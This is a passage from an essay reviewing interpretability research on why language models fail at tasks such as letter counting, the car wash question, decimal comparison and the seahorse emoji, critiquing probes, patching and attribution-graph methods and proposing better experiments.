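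To test whether one late component was responsible, the researchers reversed the output of a late MLP and halved its strength. Among failures with odd counts, this corrected about 20% of answers in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same odd-to-even mistake. An earlier trial on eight of Gemma's failures had suggested about 69%, which shows how misleading results from a handful of prompts can be. Overall, the change corrected 84 of Qwen's answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

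Suppression therefore plausibly describes some errors in some models, but it does not explain miscounting in general. Llama-3.2-1B already favours a wrong number before the block that supposedly overwrites the right one, and a change that helps Qwen hardly helps Gemma. The experiments are still evidence against the simpler explanation that models miscount because they contain no information about the count.

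### Counting in writing

All of these models are small compared with the strongest current ones, and nearly all the measurements are of answers given in one step. When Ait Hou and colleagues had three of their models list the items before giving the number, accuracy rose to between 97 and 100%. At each step, the model then only has to add one to a number already in the text. These models can evidently count step by step, even though they often can't give the total in one step.

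Qwen3-8B shows a similar difference. Garcia found that its first token was the correct digit only 22% of the time, partly because the model begins with a marker that opens its reasoning. After it wrote out its steps, 91% of its answers were correct.

Reasoning in writing does not always help, though. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on another model's written reasoning, got 45% of the common-word lists right with its reasoning switched on, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B got 70%. Ait Hou and colleagues did not ask the reasoning model to list the items first, so it may have reasoned without counting them one by one.

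None of these studies tested a leading 2026 model on letters. The closest evidence is from *DecoyCount* (2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash on pictures designed to cause miscounts. For one type of trap, accuracy improved substantially only when the prompt warned about that particular trap. For another, no warning helped much.

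## Does a model that says “walk” know the car must be there?

When a model miscounts, researchers can look for a number inside the network. The car wash question depends on the unstated fact that the car has to come along, and it is harder to say what would count as finding that fact in a hidden state. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman propose four tests and conclude that such failures are "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem", meaning that the network holds the fact but does not use it in the answer.

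They wrote 100 everyday scenarios in several versions. The original question has an unstated constraint, such as the need for the car to be there. A control question removes the constraint, and an explicit version adds a sentence that states it. They measured hidden states in two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

### The four tests

1. Knowledge: a linear probe on the last token must tell original questions from control questions with at least 80% accuracy, on scenarios left out of its training.
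2. Symmetry: the probe must do about equally well with and without the constraint.
3. Routing: the probe's score must correlate with how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the tempting one.
4. Repair: copying the last token's hidden state from the explicit version into the original must strengthen the preference for the correct answer, while copying it into the control question must change little.

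The model's preference is an answer margin, measured in nats. A gain of one nat multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e, or about 2.7.

| Test | Requirement | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (probe accuracy) | at least 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry (accuracy gap) | at most 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Routing (rank correlation) | at least 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair, original question | above +1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
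| Repair, control question | between −1 and +1 nat | −0.84 | +0.03 |

In Qwen3-14B, the copied state multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 590. In GPT-OSS-20B it had almost no effect, and Li, Krishnan and Padman call this model a "textbook routing failure". That label doesn't fit their own definition of a routing bottleneck, which requires a model to pass the other three tests and fail only routing. Qwen3-14B fits the definition, but GPT-OSS-20B also fails the repair test.

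GPT-OSS-20B's written answers are also hard to reconcile with the claim that it doesn't use the constraint. It answered 76.5% of the original questions and 86.8% of the control questions correctly. If it made all its errors on the control questions by choosing the action that the constraint would have required, its selectivity was 0.765 − 0.132, or about 0.63. By the same calculation, Qwen3-14B's was about 0.53, so GPT-OSS-20B changed its answers more often when the constraint was removed.

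### What did the probe learn?

A probe that separates original questions from control questions may be detecting the constraint or just a difference in wording. In the car wash scenario from HOB, the group's older benchmark, the original mentions a road trip the next day, while the control is about picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday. Testing on new scenarios means the probe can't succeed by memorising individual ones, but it could still learn phrasing that recurs across them. For example, if control questions are often about collecting something small, a probe could do well by detecting that.

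The group's other paper makes this worry more serious. Li, Zhang and colleagues audited 100 of HOB's control questions and found only 4 close enough to their originals to count as minimal pairs. The four-test study drew its scenarios from HOB and calls its selection CORE100. The validated pairs have a similar name, CORE-100, but testing on them began in July 2026, after the study had collected its data from commercial models in May. HOB's main car wash scenario later failed validation even after a rewrite.

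Passing the symmetry test doesn't remove the problem, because a probe that recognises two styles of phrasing should recognise both equally well. The accuracy at different layers is more informative. GPT-OSS-20B's probe reaches 87.5% at layer 4 and gains only half a point by layer 20, as we would expect if it relied mostly on the words. Qwen3-14B's probe improves from 81.5% at layer 4 to 94.5% at layer 27. This may mean that the network gradually computes what the errand requires, or just that the last token's representation contains more information about the wording at later layers. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the text would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

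More generally, it is easy for information to be present in a hidden state. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) defines routing efficiency as the share of the available information that a model's answers reflect:

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Here V is the correct answer, H is the hidden state, Y is the model's answer, and I is mutual information, as in Harding's criterion. The wording of a question determines its correct answer, so any hidden state that preserves the wording carries all the information about V, even if the network has inferred nothing from it. A low ratio could therefore mean that the network worked out the constraint and then ignored it, or that it never worked out the constraint.

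The routing test has a different problem. It compares the probe's score with the model's preference for the correct answer, and the correct answer is different in the two versions. Suppose the invented travel network has w = 2, so that it answers every nearby question correctly:

| Question | c | "Walk" | "Drive" | Lead of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the car | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
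| Buy a gift card | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The constraint fully determines this network's choice, yet c does not predict the size of the correct answer's lead. The correlation would be zero if the researchers pooled the two versions, and they don't say whether they did. They could avoid the problem by correlating the probe's score with the preference for the action that the constraint requires, whether or not that action is correct.

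### Does the repair add the constraint or release it?

The donor prompt in the repair test explicitly states the constraint. Adding that sentence raised accuracy on written answers from about 76% to 94% in both models, so a hidden state from the donor prompt can contain information from the sentence. Copying that state into the model's run on the original question may therefore supply a fact the model had not inferred.

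The invented network suggests an even less favourable reading. If the network already has c = 1 on a question it fails, copying in another c = 1 changes nothing. If c is wrongly 0 and w is 3, copying in c = 1 moves the margin for "walk" from 1 to −2 and corrects the answer. We would therefore expect a large repair if the constraint had been missing, and no repair if it was already there but had too little influence. Real hidden states contain much more than one number, so this doesn't prove that Qwen3-14B lacked the constraint, but its 6.38 nats are at least as compatible with missing knowledge as with blocked knowledge.

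Jo similarly argues that the four-step prompt adds no information and only makes the model write down what it already has. But the model may work out the constraint for the first time while it writes.

Li, Krishnan and Padman take the small change on the control questions (−0.84 nats) as a sign that the repair is specific. But if the copied state meant "the car must come along", it should make the model give the wrong answer about the gift card. In the invented network with w = 3, copying c = 1 into the gift card question changes "walk" to "drive", so a network that uses the constraint perfectly would fail the repair test. The state's very different effects on Qwen3-14B's two questions remain unexplained. Perhaps the later layers used the earlier words of each question, which the patch left unchanged.

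The averages also don't show whether patching changed any wrong answers, and the study doesn't report how many it corrected. The researchers patched all 100 scenarios, including those the model already got right, and Qwen3-14B favoured the correct answer by 1.40 nats on average before patching. If 76 solved scenarios gained 8.4 nats each and the other 24 gained nothing, the average gain would still be 6.38 nats.

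An average repair might not be enough to change the model's answer to the car wash question. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B favoured "walk" by an average of 12.0 nats across six wordings of the question. Subtracting the average repair of 6.38 nats would leave "walk" ahead by 5.6 nats, or odds of about 275 to 1. This comparison is rough because the two studies may have scored answers slightly differently, and the patch may have had a larger effect on some scenarios than on others.

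GPT-OSS-20B's result is hard to interpret, partly because the patch covered only one layer and one position. The researchers also measured the model's preference at the first token after the prompt, when its answer may not have been determined yet. On control questions, the average preference for the correct answer at that token was only 0.05 nats, although the model's written answers were right 86.8% of the time. As with restoration scores for letter counting, we would also need the model's preference on the explicit version without any patching. If that was also near zero, the donor state had almost no preference to transfer.

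### Which claims survive?

Graders tend to over-apply a constraint they have been told about. This could affect the results for written answers, which another language model graded using a prompt from the HOB project. When two people regraded a sample of answers to HOB-type questions, they agreed with HOB's grader on 87% and 75% of the control answers, compared with 89 to 97% of the others. The probe and patching results aren't affected, because they come from the researchers' own labels and the models' probabilities.

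The study's earlier results on prompting look much worse than the later ones. When Li, Krishnan and Padman told models to think step by step, accuracy on control questions fell by 40 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 47 for GPT-5.4, 57 for DeepSeek R1 and 64 for GPT-OSS-120B. On the validated pairs, where a simple program graded the answers, a similar instruction raised the rate at which the same four models over-applied constraints by at most 1.3 points. The items and answer format also changed, so the change of grader may not explain the whole difference. But the later results contradict the claim that every prompt makes models much more likely to apply absent constraints. One table also gives Claude Opus 4.6 an accuracy of −0.02 on control questions, which is impossible.

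Dividing models into those that over-apply constraints and those that under-apply them is also unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B was the clearest case of under-application, with accuracy 19 points lower on original questions than on controls, but on the validated pairs its accuracy was 11 points higher on the originals.

The study shows that hidden states in both models carry information that separates the two kinds of question, though this information may only reflect the questions' wording. It also shows that both models can act on a constraint once a prompt states it. An irrelevant sentence in the same place didn't help, and accuracy with it was 69.4% for both models. In Qwen3-14B, one late hidden state can greatly change the answer margin. None of this shows that the models had worked out the constraint on the questions they failed, so it doesn't support the claim that such failures are "not a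 knowledge problem".

### Is the answer fixed before the reasoning?

If a model settles on "walk" before it reasons, it might mention the need for the car later without changing its answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) looked for early commitment in Qwen3-8B. Across 210 replies under five system prompts, the model first recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no clear recommendation in the other six. The four-step format that had helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced "walk" every time.

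Letting the model reason before answering hardly helped. A first run had suggested that it helped, but Jo read the replies and found that a 1,024-token limit had cut many of them off before they reached an answer. With a 4,096-token limit, most of the apparent improvement disappeared.

Jo used an activation oracle to read the answer before the model wrote it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about hidden states that researchers insert into it. Unlike a linear probe, it needs no training on the car wash question. Jo took hidden states from the middle layer in 22 replies and asked the oracle whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". At the position just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of the 22. On eight unrelated prompts, on subjects such as recipes and arithmetic, it answered "walk" in only 4 of 23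 usable readings, so it wasn't simply biased towards that word.

Jo also checked whether the oracle was repeating nearby words. Eight of the short passages it read contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", and it still answered "walk" for five of them.

Six of the 22 replies recommended "drive", and in five of those the oracle also answered "walk" just before the recommendation. Jo suggests that "walk" is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it late. But if the oracle were detecting a decision, it would be wrong about five of these six decisions immediately before the model stated them. It might instead be detecting that the question is about a short trip. Unrelated prompts can't rule this out. A better comparison would be walk-or-drive questions about nearby places that the model reliably answers with "drive".

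The evidence that the model commits to an answer before any reasoning is weaker still. Of the 16 replies that recommended walking, the oracle's answer was "walk" in 6 at the start of the reply and in 10 just before the recommendation. The increase was not statistically significant, so Jo doesn't claim that the commitment grows as the model writes.

Jo calls the internal results preliminary. They come from one model, one question and one layer, and Jo chose replies in which the recommendation was easy to locate. The oracle was also very sensitive to the wording of the question. As a positive control, Jo included the written recommendation in what the oracle read. The oracle identified "walk" in only 2 of 16 replies when asked openly what answer the model would give, but in 11 when the question offered "walk or drive".

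Jo asked the oracle about the answer but not about the car, so even a reliable reading of "walk" would not show whether the model represented the need to bring it. A model could reach "walk" early because it had not represented that need, or because the short distance had outweighed the need.

Some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies give more direct evidence on that point. In one version of the long interview-coaching prompt, Jo found that 7 of 20 replies stated the constraint that the car must be there and 6 recommended driving, but only 2 did both. So five replies stated the constraint without clearly recommending driving. This suggests that a model can state the constraint without basing its advice on it, though it may have worked out the constraint only after giving its answer.

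### An experiment that could decide

The invented network can represent three explanations of the car wash failure: the model never works out that the car must be there, it works this out but the information doesn't affect the answer, or the information does affect the answer but the short distance outweighs it. The network answers "walk" in all three cases. The table shows what happens to its margin for "walk", m = 1 − w × c, when an experimenter sets c to 0 or 1.

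| Explanation | Network | Margin now | With c set to 0 | With c set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never formed | c wrongly 0, w = 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Formed but not connected | c = 1, w = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Formed but outweighed | c = 1, w = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Li, Krishnan and Padman tried only an intervention like the one in the last column. Researchers should also remove the constraint from a question the model gets wrong, to test whether the model never represented the constraint or represented it but gave more weight to something else. If the constraint had some effect, the model should favour "walk" even more strongly without it. This test only removes information, so it can't give the model the missing fact.

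The questions would need to stop a probe from relying on individual words. One option is to mention two vehicles: "My car is at home and my van is at the car wash." The person lives nearby and wants to wash either the car or the van. In another version, the vehicles swap places. The correct answer is "drive" if the vehicle that needs washing is at home and "walk" if it is already at the car wash. Across the four combinations, every word appears equally often with each answer, so a classifier that only counts words would score 50%. The questions leave out the fact that a vehicle has to be present to be washed. The probe's training questions should also cover other errands, such as taking a bicycle to a repair shop, so that it doesn't just learn facts about car washes.

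Researchers would train the probe on questions the model answers correctly and then apply it to matched questions it gets wrong. They would also use the solved questions to find which part of the hidden state carries the constraint, and replace only that part with its value from a question without the constraint. As a positive control, this replacement should change "drive" to "walk" on the solved questions. If it doesn't, a null result on the failed questions would be uninformative. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) likewise drew no conclusion about causes when a check on its method failed. It had tried to change a model's answer by pushing the hidden states in the direction a probe had learned.

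The same study's next intervention included two controls worth adding here. An arbitrary change of the same size had almost no effect, and copying a state from another mention of the same candidate answer left that answer in place about 98% of the time. The effect therefore depended on which candidate the copied state represented, not on the size of the change. For the car wash, one control would replace the model's representation of the constraint with the one from another question where the constraint also applies, which should not change the answer.

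A test of what happens when the constraint is added should use a donor question that the model solves without being told the constraint. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that process images and text, copying states from a matching input that the model answered correctly. The donor for the car wash question should also involve a short distance, or its hidden state might make "drive" more likely only because the donor's destination is far away.

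As a further check, we can weaken the effect of distance by lowering n from 1 to 0.6. In the "outweighed" network, the score for "walk" then falls to 1.2 while "drive" stays at 1.5, so the answer changes to "drive". For the gift card, "drive" scores only 1, so the answer is still "walk". In the other two networks, the answer is "walk" for both errands. Varying the distance in the text, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did, can't rule out word association. In Qwen3-14B, changing the purpose of the trip to buying a coffee had only about a thirtieth of the effect of changing the distance to 100 km. The comparison is rough because 100 km is an extreme change, but it gives little evidence that the model's preference depends much on the car being needed.

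The researchers should report results for each failed question, since an average could mix questions where the model never formed the constraint with questions where the constraint was outweighed. They should also repeat the interventions at several layers and positions, and measure the answer at the point where the model gives it. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that neither a probe nor the output alone identifies how a model normally gets from information to action, so the design needs both interventions as well as the probe.

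A model might represent the need for the car one way on the questions it solves and another way on the questions it fails. A probe trained on the solved questions could then miss the constraint on the failed ones, and removing the part of the hidden state that the probe identified would have no effect there. The experiment would wrongly suggest that the model never formed the constraint, when it had done so by a separate mechanism.

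## What would a full explanation of one failure have to contain?

If the experiment proposed for the car wash question showed that a model represents the need for the car but gives more weight to the short distance, researchers would know what kind of failure it was. A full explanation would also have to include where in the network the distance gains its influence, which other questions go wrong for the same reason, and how many of the model's "walk" answers this accounts for.

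### Six requirements

Each requirement below excludes a kind of explanation that can look convincing and still be wrong or incomplete.

1. It explains why the model gave this answer instead of the right one. Most of what a network does when it answers wrongly, it also does when it answers correctly, such as recognising the words and preparing to name one of two options. An accurate description of all that would leave the error unexplained. The explanation therefore has to compare the failure with a closely matched success, for instance the same question in a wording that the model gets right.

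2. It names the stage at which the failure and the success diverge. A misplaced threshold needs a different remedy from a concept that training never formed. The difference may also become visible long after it arises. If the logit lens shows two answers separating at layer 25, the cause could still be something that happened at layer 6.

3. It offers an intervention that repairs the failure and spares control cases. Adding 10 to the logit of "drive" would fix every car wash question, but the model would then also recommend driving next door for a gift card. The change that Ait Hou and colleagues made to a late component in Qwen also fails this requirement, because it spoiled more correct counts than it repaired.

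4. It predicts new failures and new successes. Anyone can adjust an account until it fits the prompt that inspired it. Predictions about untested questions can turn out false, and they have to include successes, because an account that predicts failure everywhere will always find some.

5. It states how much of the effect it covers. A component can contribute to an error without being the main cause.

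6. If possible, it traces the mechanism to training. This would explain why the network has the mechanism at all, and might suggest how to avoid it in the next model. It is the one optional requirement. If someone had typed in the same weights by hand, the network would make the same error in the same way, and the first five parts of the explanation would still be true.

Ma and Rui give a good example of stating coverage. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied how models complete rhyming couplets. In Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, they replaced the hidden state at the end of the first line with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the best layer, the second line then ended in the new rhyme 63% of the time. They next replaced only the outputs of five attention heads at that position, which gave 46%:

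coverage = effect of the proposed mechanism / effect of replacing the whole state = 46 / 63 ≈ 73%

A stricter test changed only what these heads had picked up from the rhyme word, and the figure rose to 57%, or about 90% of the reference. These percentages are imprecise, since they come from five pairs of prompts and the 95% interval for the reference runs from 48 to 78%. They also describe coverage within only one task, and a full explanation should also report how many of a model's failures share the same mechanism.

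Linking a failure to training can help explain why it occurs. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI explained why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality and to training that gave playful replies higher ratings. Some users had noticed more goblins even without that personality. OpenAI also instructed its latest model never to mention goblins, or several other creatures, unless they were clearly relevant. That instruction may stop the behaviour, but it would not have explained the cause.

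### How a model adds 36 and 59

The most detailed accounts of single answers come from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to examine Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model. An attribution graph diagrams the steps a network took from one prompt to one output. The companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describes the method.

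The researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLPs. It has 30 million features, each active on only a few texts and often matching something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. They run the substitute on a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They then draw these contributions as a graph, remove the weak connections, and group similar features by hand. The substitute never matches the original exactly, so the graph includes error nodes for whatever the features fail to capture.

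The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by changing features in that model. One graph suggested that the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first identifying the state as Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

For 36 + 59, the graph contained two main routes. One produced a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

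When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph contained no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic by a separate process. If so, a model's stated reason for recommending a walk to the car wash is weak evidence of what caused the recommendation.

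The account of addition meets the prediction requirement unusually well. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active where there was no visible sum, including in a list of academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal was founded ended in 9, so the volume's year had to end in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

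The account explains a success, since the model added 36 and 59 correctly, but it also suggests what failures would look like. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model outputs the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit. If that digit is 5, any estimate between 90 and 100 gives 95, but an estimate of 88 gives 85. A fault in the rough route should therefore produce answers that are off by exactly 10. A fault in the last-digit route should change the last digit. Collecting a few hundred wrong sums would show whether errors divide this way.

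The method's weakest point is its coverage. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose those prompts themselves, so we can't infer from the estimate how often the method would explain a failure. The graphs also take the model's attention as given. If a model recommends walking because its attention heads bring too little information from the word "wash" to the end of the question, the graph would show the effects of the missing information but not why it was missing.

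### Comparing 9.8 with 9.11

In 2024, many language models wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.8. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, studied this error in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a tool that finds and describes active neurons, the single units inside the model's MLPs. *Monitor* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that neurons associated with Bible verses and with the attacks of 11 September were active on the question. When the researchers switched off the Bible neurons, the model answered correctly.

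This makes some sense, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Software versions and report sections follow the same order, so the neurons may have a broader role than their label suggests. On this account, the model has a sound rule for ordering verses, versions and sections, but applies it to a question about decimals. It might also have a good concept of decimal size. A useful control would be to ask the model which of two verses comes later. If the neurons do what their label suggests, switching them off should make those answers less accurate.

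Other explanations blame the way models receive numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 9.11 often reaches a model as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", so the model may simply compare 11 with 9. This explanation makes clear predictions, and a later study of the same Llama model allows a rough check. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked about five pairs of numbers in a question-and-answer format:

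| Pair | Larger number | Prediction from comparing the last tokens | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.12 | right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.85 | right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.4 | 3.25 | right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.9 | 10.11 | wrong |

The explanation predicts five errors, but the model made two. Ordering the numbers like verses would produce the same five errors, so neither account is complete. Sandoval also found that the model answered the 9.8 question correctly in a plainer format. The numbers are the same in both formats, so their tokens alone can't explain why the model fails in only one of them.

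Sandoval's study seems at first to meet nearly the whole standard. It compares a failing format with a working one and finds that they diverge at layer 25. Copying the output of the attention heads at layer 10 from the working format to the failing one repairs the error, and the reverse copy causes it. Only even-numbered heads work, and any eight of those 16 are enough.

But the evidence is much weaker than this summary suggests. Sandoval reports that the repair worked in all 1,000 trials, with the model set to always choose its most probable token. Repeating a prompt under that setting should give the same result every time, so the 1,000 trials provide about as much evidence as one. The repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11, the only other pair that showed the error. The main text also describes the question-and-answer format as the one that fails, but an appendix lists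 it as the one that succeeds.

The claim about layer 25 has a separate problem. Sandoval used the logit lens to track the probability of "9" as the first token of the correct answer. But "9" is also the first token of "9.11", so a rise in its probability shows that the model is about to name a number, but not which one. To find where the answers diverge, a researcher would have to measure the margin between "8" and "11" after the model has written "9.".

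The model's hidden states seem to encode how big these numbers are. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained linear probes to predict a number's base-2 logarithm from the hidden states of Mistral-7B, an open model. On one dataset that mixed ordinary decimals with scientific notation, the probes accounted for more than 99.8% of the variation.

That precision may still be too low for this question. The logarithms of 9.8 and 9.11 differ by only about 0.105. Suppose the logarithms in a dataset have a standard deviation of 5, an invented figure for numbers of very different sizes. A probe that leaves 0.2% of the variation unexplained then has a typical error of

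5 × √0.002 ≈ 0.22

which is about twice the difference it would have to detect. The model may therefore represent size well enough to tell tens from thousands and still have to rely on digits to compare 9.8 with 9.11. For that reason, a probe offered as part of an explanation needs testing on pairs as close as the one the model got wrong.

### The seahorse emoji

There has never been a seahorse emoji, yet in 2025 ChatGPT would answer that one existed and then fail to produce it. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes long replies that repeatedly contradicted themselves. Theia Vogel investigated the error with the logit lens in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025).

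The explanation concerns the network's last step. According to a passage quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a model about to write a word builds a final hidden state similar to that word's output weights. For the seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", but no token matches the combination.

A small invented example shows what happens next. Let the final state have three numbers, for sea, horse and emoji, with the values 1, 1 and 2. Each token's logit is a weighted sum of the three:

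| Token | Weights for sea, horse, emoji | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | 1, 0, 1 | 3 |
| Horse emoji | 0, 1, 1 | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | 1, 1, 1 | 4 |

The last token is missing from the vocabulary, so the model outputs a fish or horse emoji. That emoji then becomes part of the text, and the model may detect the mismatch and try again.

This account identifies the stage at which the process fails and explains why a matched case succeeds, since the same process works for an emoji that exists. It also predicts similar trouble with other emojis that people wrongly expect to exist. But the evidence from the logit lens is limited because, as Lincroft and colleagues note, the information a model relies on may not appear among the top-ranked tokens. A stronger test would replace "seahorse" with "dolphin" in the hidden state and leave the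 "emoji" part alone. If the account is right, the model should then produce a dolphin emoji without difficulty.

The missing token explains why the model writes a fish, but the model's earlier claim that the emoji exists is a separate error that needs its own explanation. *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, as quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, offers two guesses. Many people believe the emoji exists, so the claim may appear in training text. Or models may infer it from the many other sea animals that have emojis, as people perhaps do. Researchers could test this by training a small model on text with every mention of a seahorse emoji removed. If the model still claimed that the emoji existed, it would have to be generalising.

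Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly when heise online asked them. But both also had information about the blog post on the error, so their answers don't show that their networks handle missing emojis better.

### When a patch opens a dormant route

The repair requirement relies on interventions, which can change the answer through a route that the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens in subspace patching, where researchers copy only part of a hidden state, usually its component along one direction. They often find the direction by searching for the one whose patch has the largest effect.

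Two numbers are enough to produce the problem. Suppose a version of the invented travel network stores the constraint in c, but no later step reads c. A second number, k, does affect the answer, but it is 0 on every ordinary question. For nearby places,

logit("walk") = 2

logit("drive") = 1 + 4k

The state (c, k) is (1, 0) for the car wash and (0, 0) for the gift card, and the network answers "walk" to both. A researcher copies the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the car wash run into the gift card run. The component of (1, 0) along that direction is (0.5, 0.5), and the component of (0, 0) is zero, so the patched state is (0.5, 0.5). The logit for "drive" rises to 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, which changes the answer to "drive".

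The network doesn't use this direction to apply the constraint, although the patching result makes it look as if it does. Here, c carries the information about the constraint, k influences the output, and only the patch connects them. Copying c alone changes nothing, and neither does copying k alone, because k is 0 in both runs. Copying the whole state also changes nothing, which is the easiest warning sign to check. If copying part of a state has a much larger effect than copying all of it, the patch has probably created a route that the network doesn't normally use.

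Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because explanations that seem right can also meet it. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the claim that these illusions are common, but the two-number example still works, so a change in the answer isn't enough to identify the route the model normally uses.

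Much of the patching evidence on counting and the car wash avoids this problem because the researchers copied complete hidden states. Attribution graphs have a related problem. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which ordinary text might never produce.

An explanation is better supported when different methods agree. Ma and Rui patched whole states taken from real prompts, then repeated the test by adding a direction associated with a rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, both methods showed that control over the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, neither method had much effect at the line break, although probes could decode the coming rhyme there. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of planning at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in about half the poems they examined. An explanation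 of how one model rhymes may therefore be wrong for another model that rhymes just as well.

### When a mapping can fit any algorithm

Sometimes researchers start with an algorithm and try to show that a network carries it out. They look for a mapping from hidden states to the algorithm's variables, such as whether the car has to be there. Then they change a variable's value, make the corresponding change to the hidden state, and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would.

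Most studies use linear mappings. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The assumptions are roughly that different inputs keep different hidden states and that the later layers can produce every answer. In one experiment, their mappings passed all the intervention tests on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

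The mapping succeeds because it computes whether the car is needed. A hidden state that still distinguishes "car wash" from "gift card" contains enough information for a powerful mapping to do this. The mapping can also learn which hidden states make the later layers output "drive". Whenever a researcher switches the variable on, the mapping selects one of those states, and the network behaves as if it used the constraint, even if it never computed it.

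Allowing only linear mappings is not enough, because they cannot read a constraint stored as agreement between two numbers. The dilemma in the title is that researchers may miss the algorithm if they use a simple mapping, but a complicated one may lead them to find an algorithm the network doesn't use. They can partly address this by fitting the same kind of mapping to a network with random weights and measuring how much better it does on the trained one, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks suggest.

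Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point to another remedy in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, arguing that these questions are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. A mapping that only memorises which states lead to which answers should fail on errands unlike those used to fit it, so the prediction requirement matters much more for complicated mappings. The new cases must differ substantially from the old ones, because a mapping fitted to 500 questions about car washes could easily succeed on another.

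### When several circuits explain the same behaviour

More than one explanation can pass every test. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found many different circuits, meaning parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. A single circuit could also have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network.

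Backup components are one way this can happen. Suppose three attention heads each carry the constraint to the end of the car wash question, and the network's answer follows the majority. Any two of the heads are enough to reproduce all the network's answers, so each of the three possible pairs is an equally good circuit. A researcher who changed one head at a time would never see an answer change, and would conclude that none of the heads mattered.

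Ma and Rui's results look somewhat like this. They ranked the heads in Gemma-3-27B by how strongly each attended to the rhyme word. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none, but patching five changed the rhyme nearly half the time. Those five are enough to produce most of the effect, but another group of heads might work as well.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not always matter. If two circuits support the same predictions and repairs, an engineer can use either to fix the error. This seems right for engineering, but less satisfactory for deciding whether the model has a concept. Suppose again that the car must come along whenever two numbers, each 0 or 1, are equal. One algorithm checks for "both 1" and "both 0", and answers "drive" if it finds either. Another checks whether the first number is larger and whether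 the second is, and answers "drive" if neither is. They give the same answer in all four cases, but only the first has an internal step that represents "both 1".

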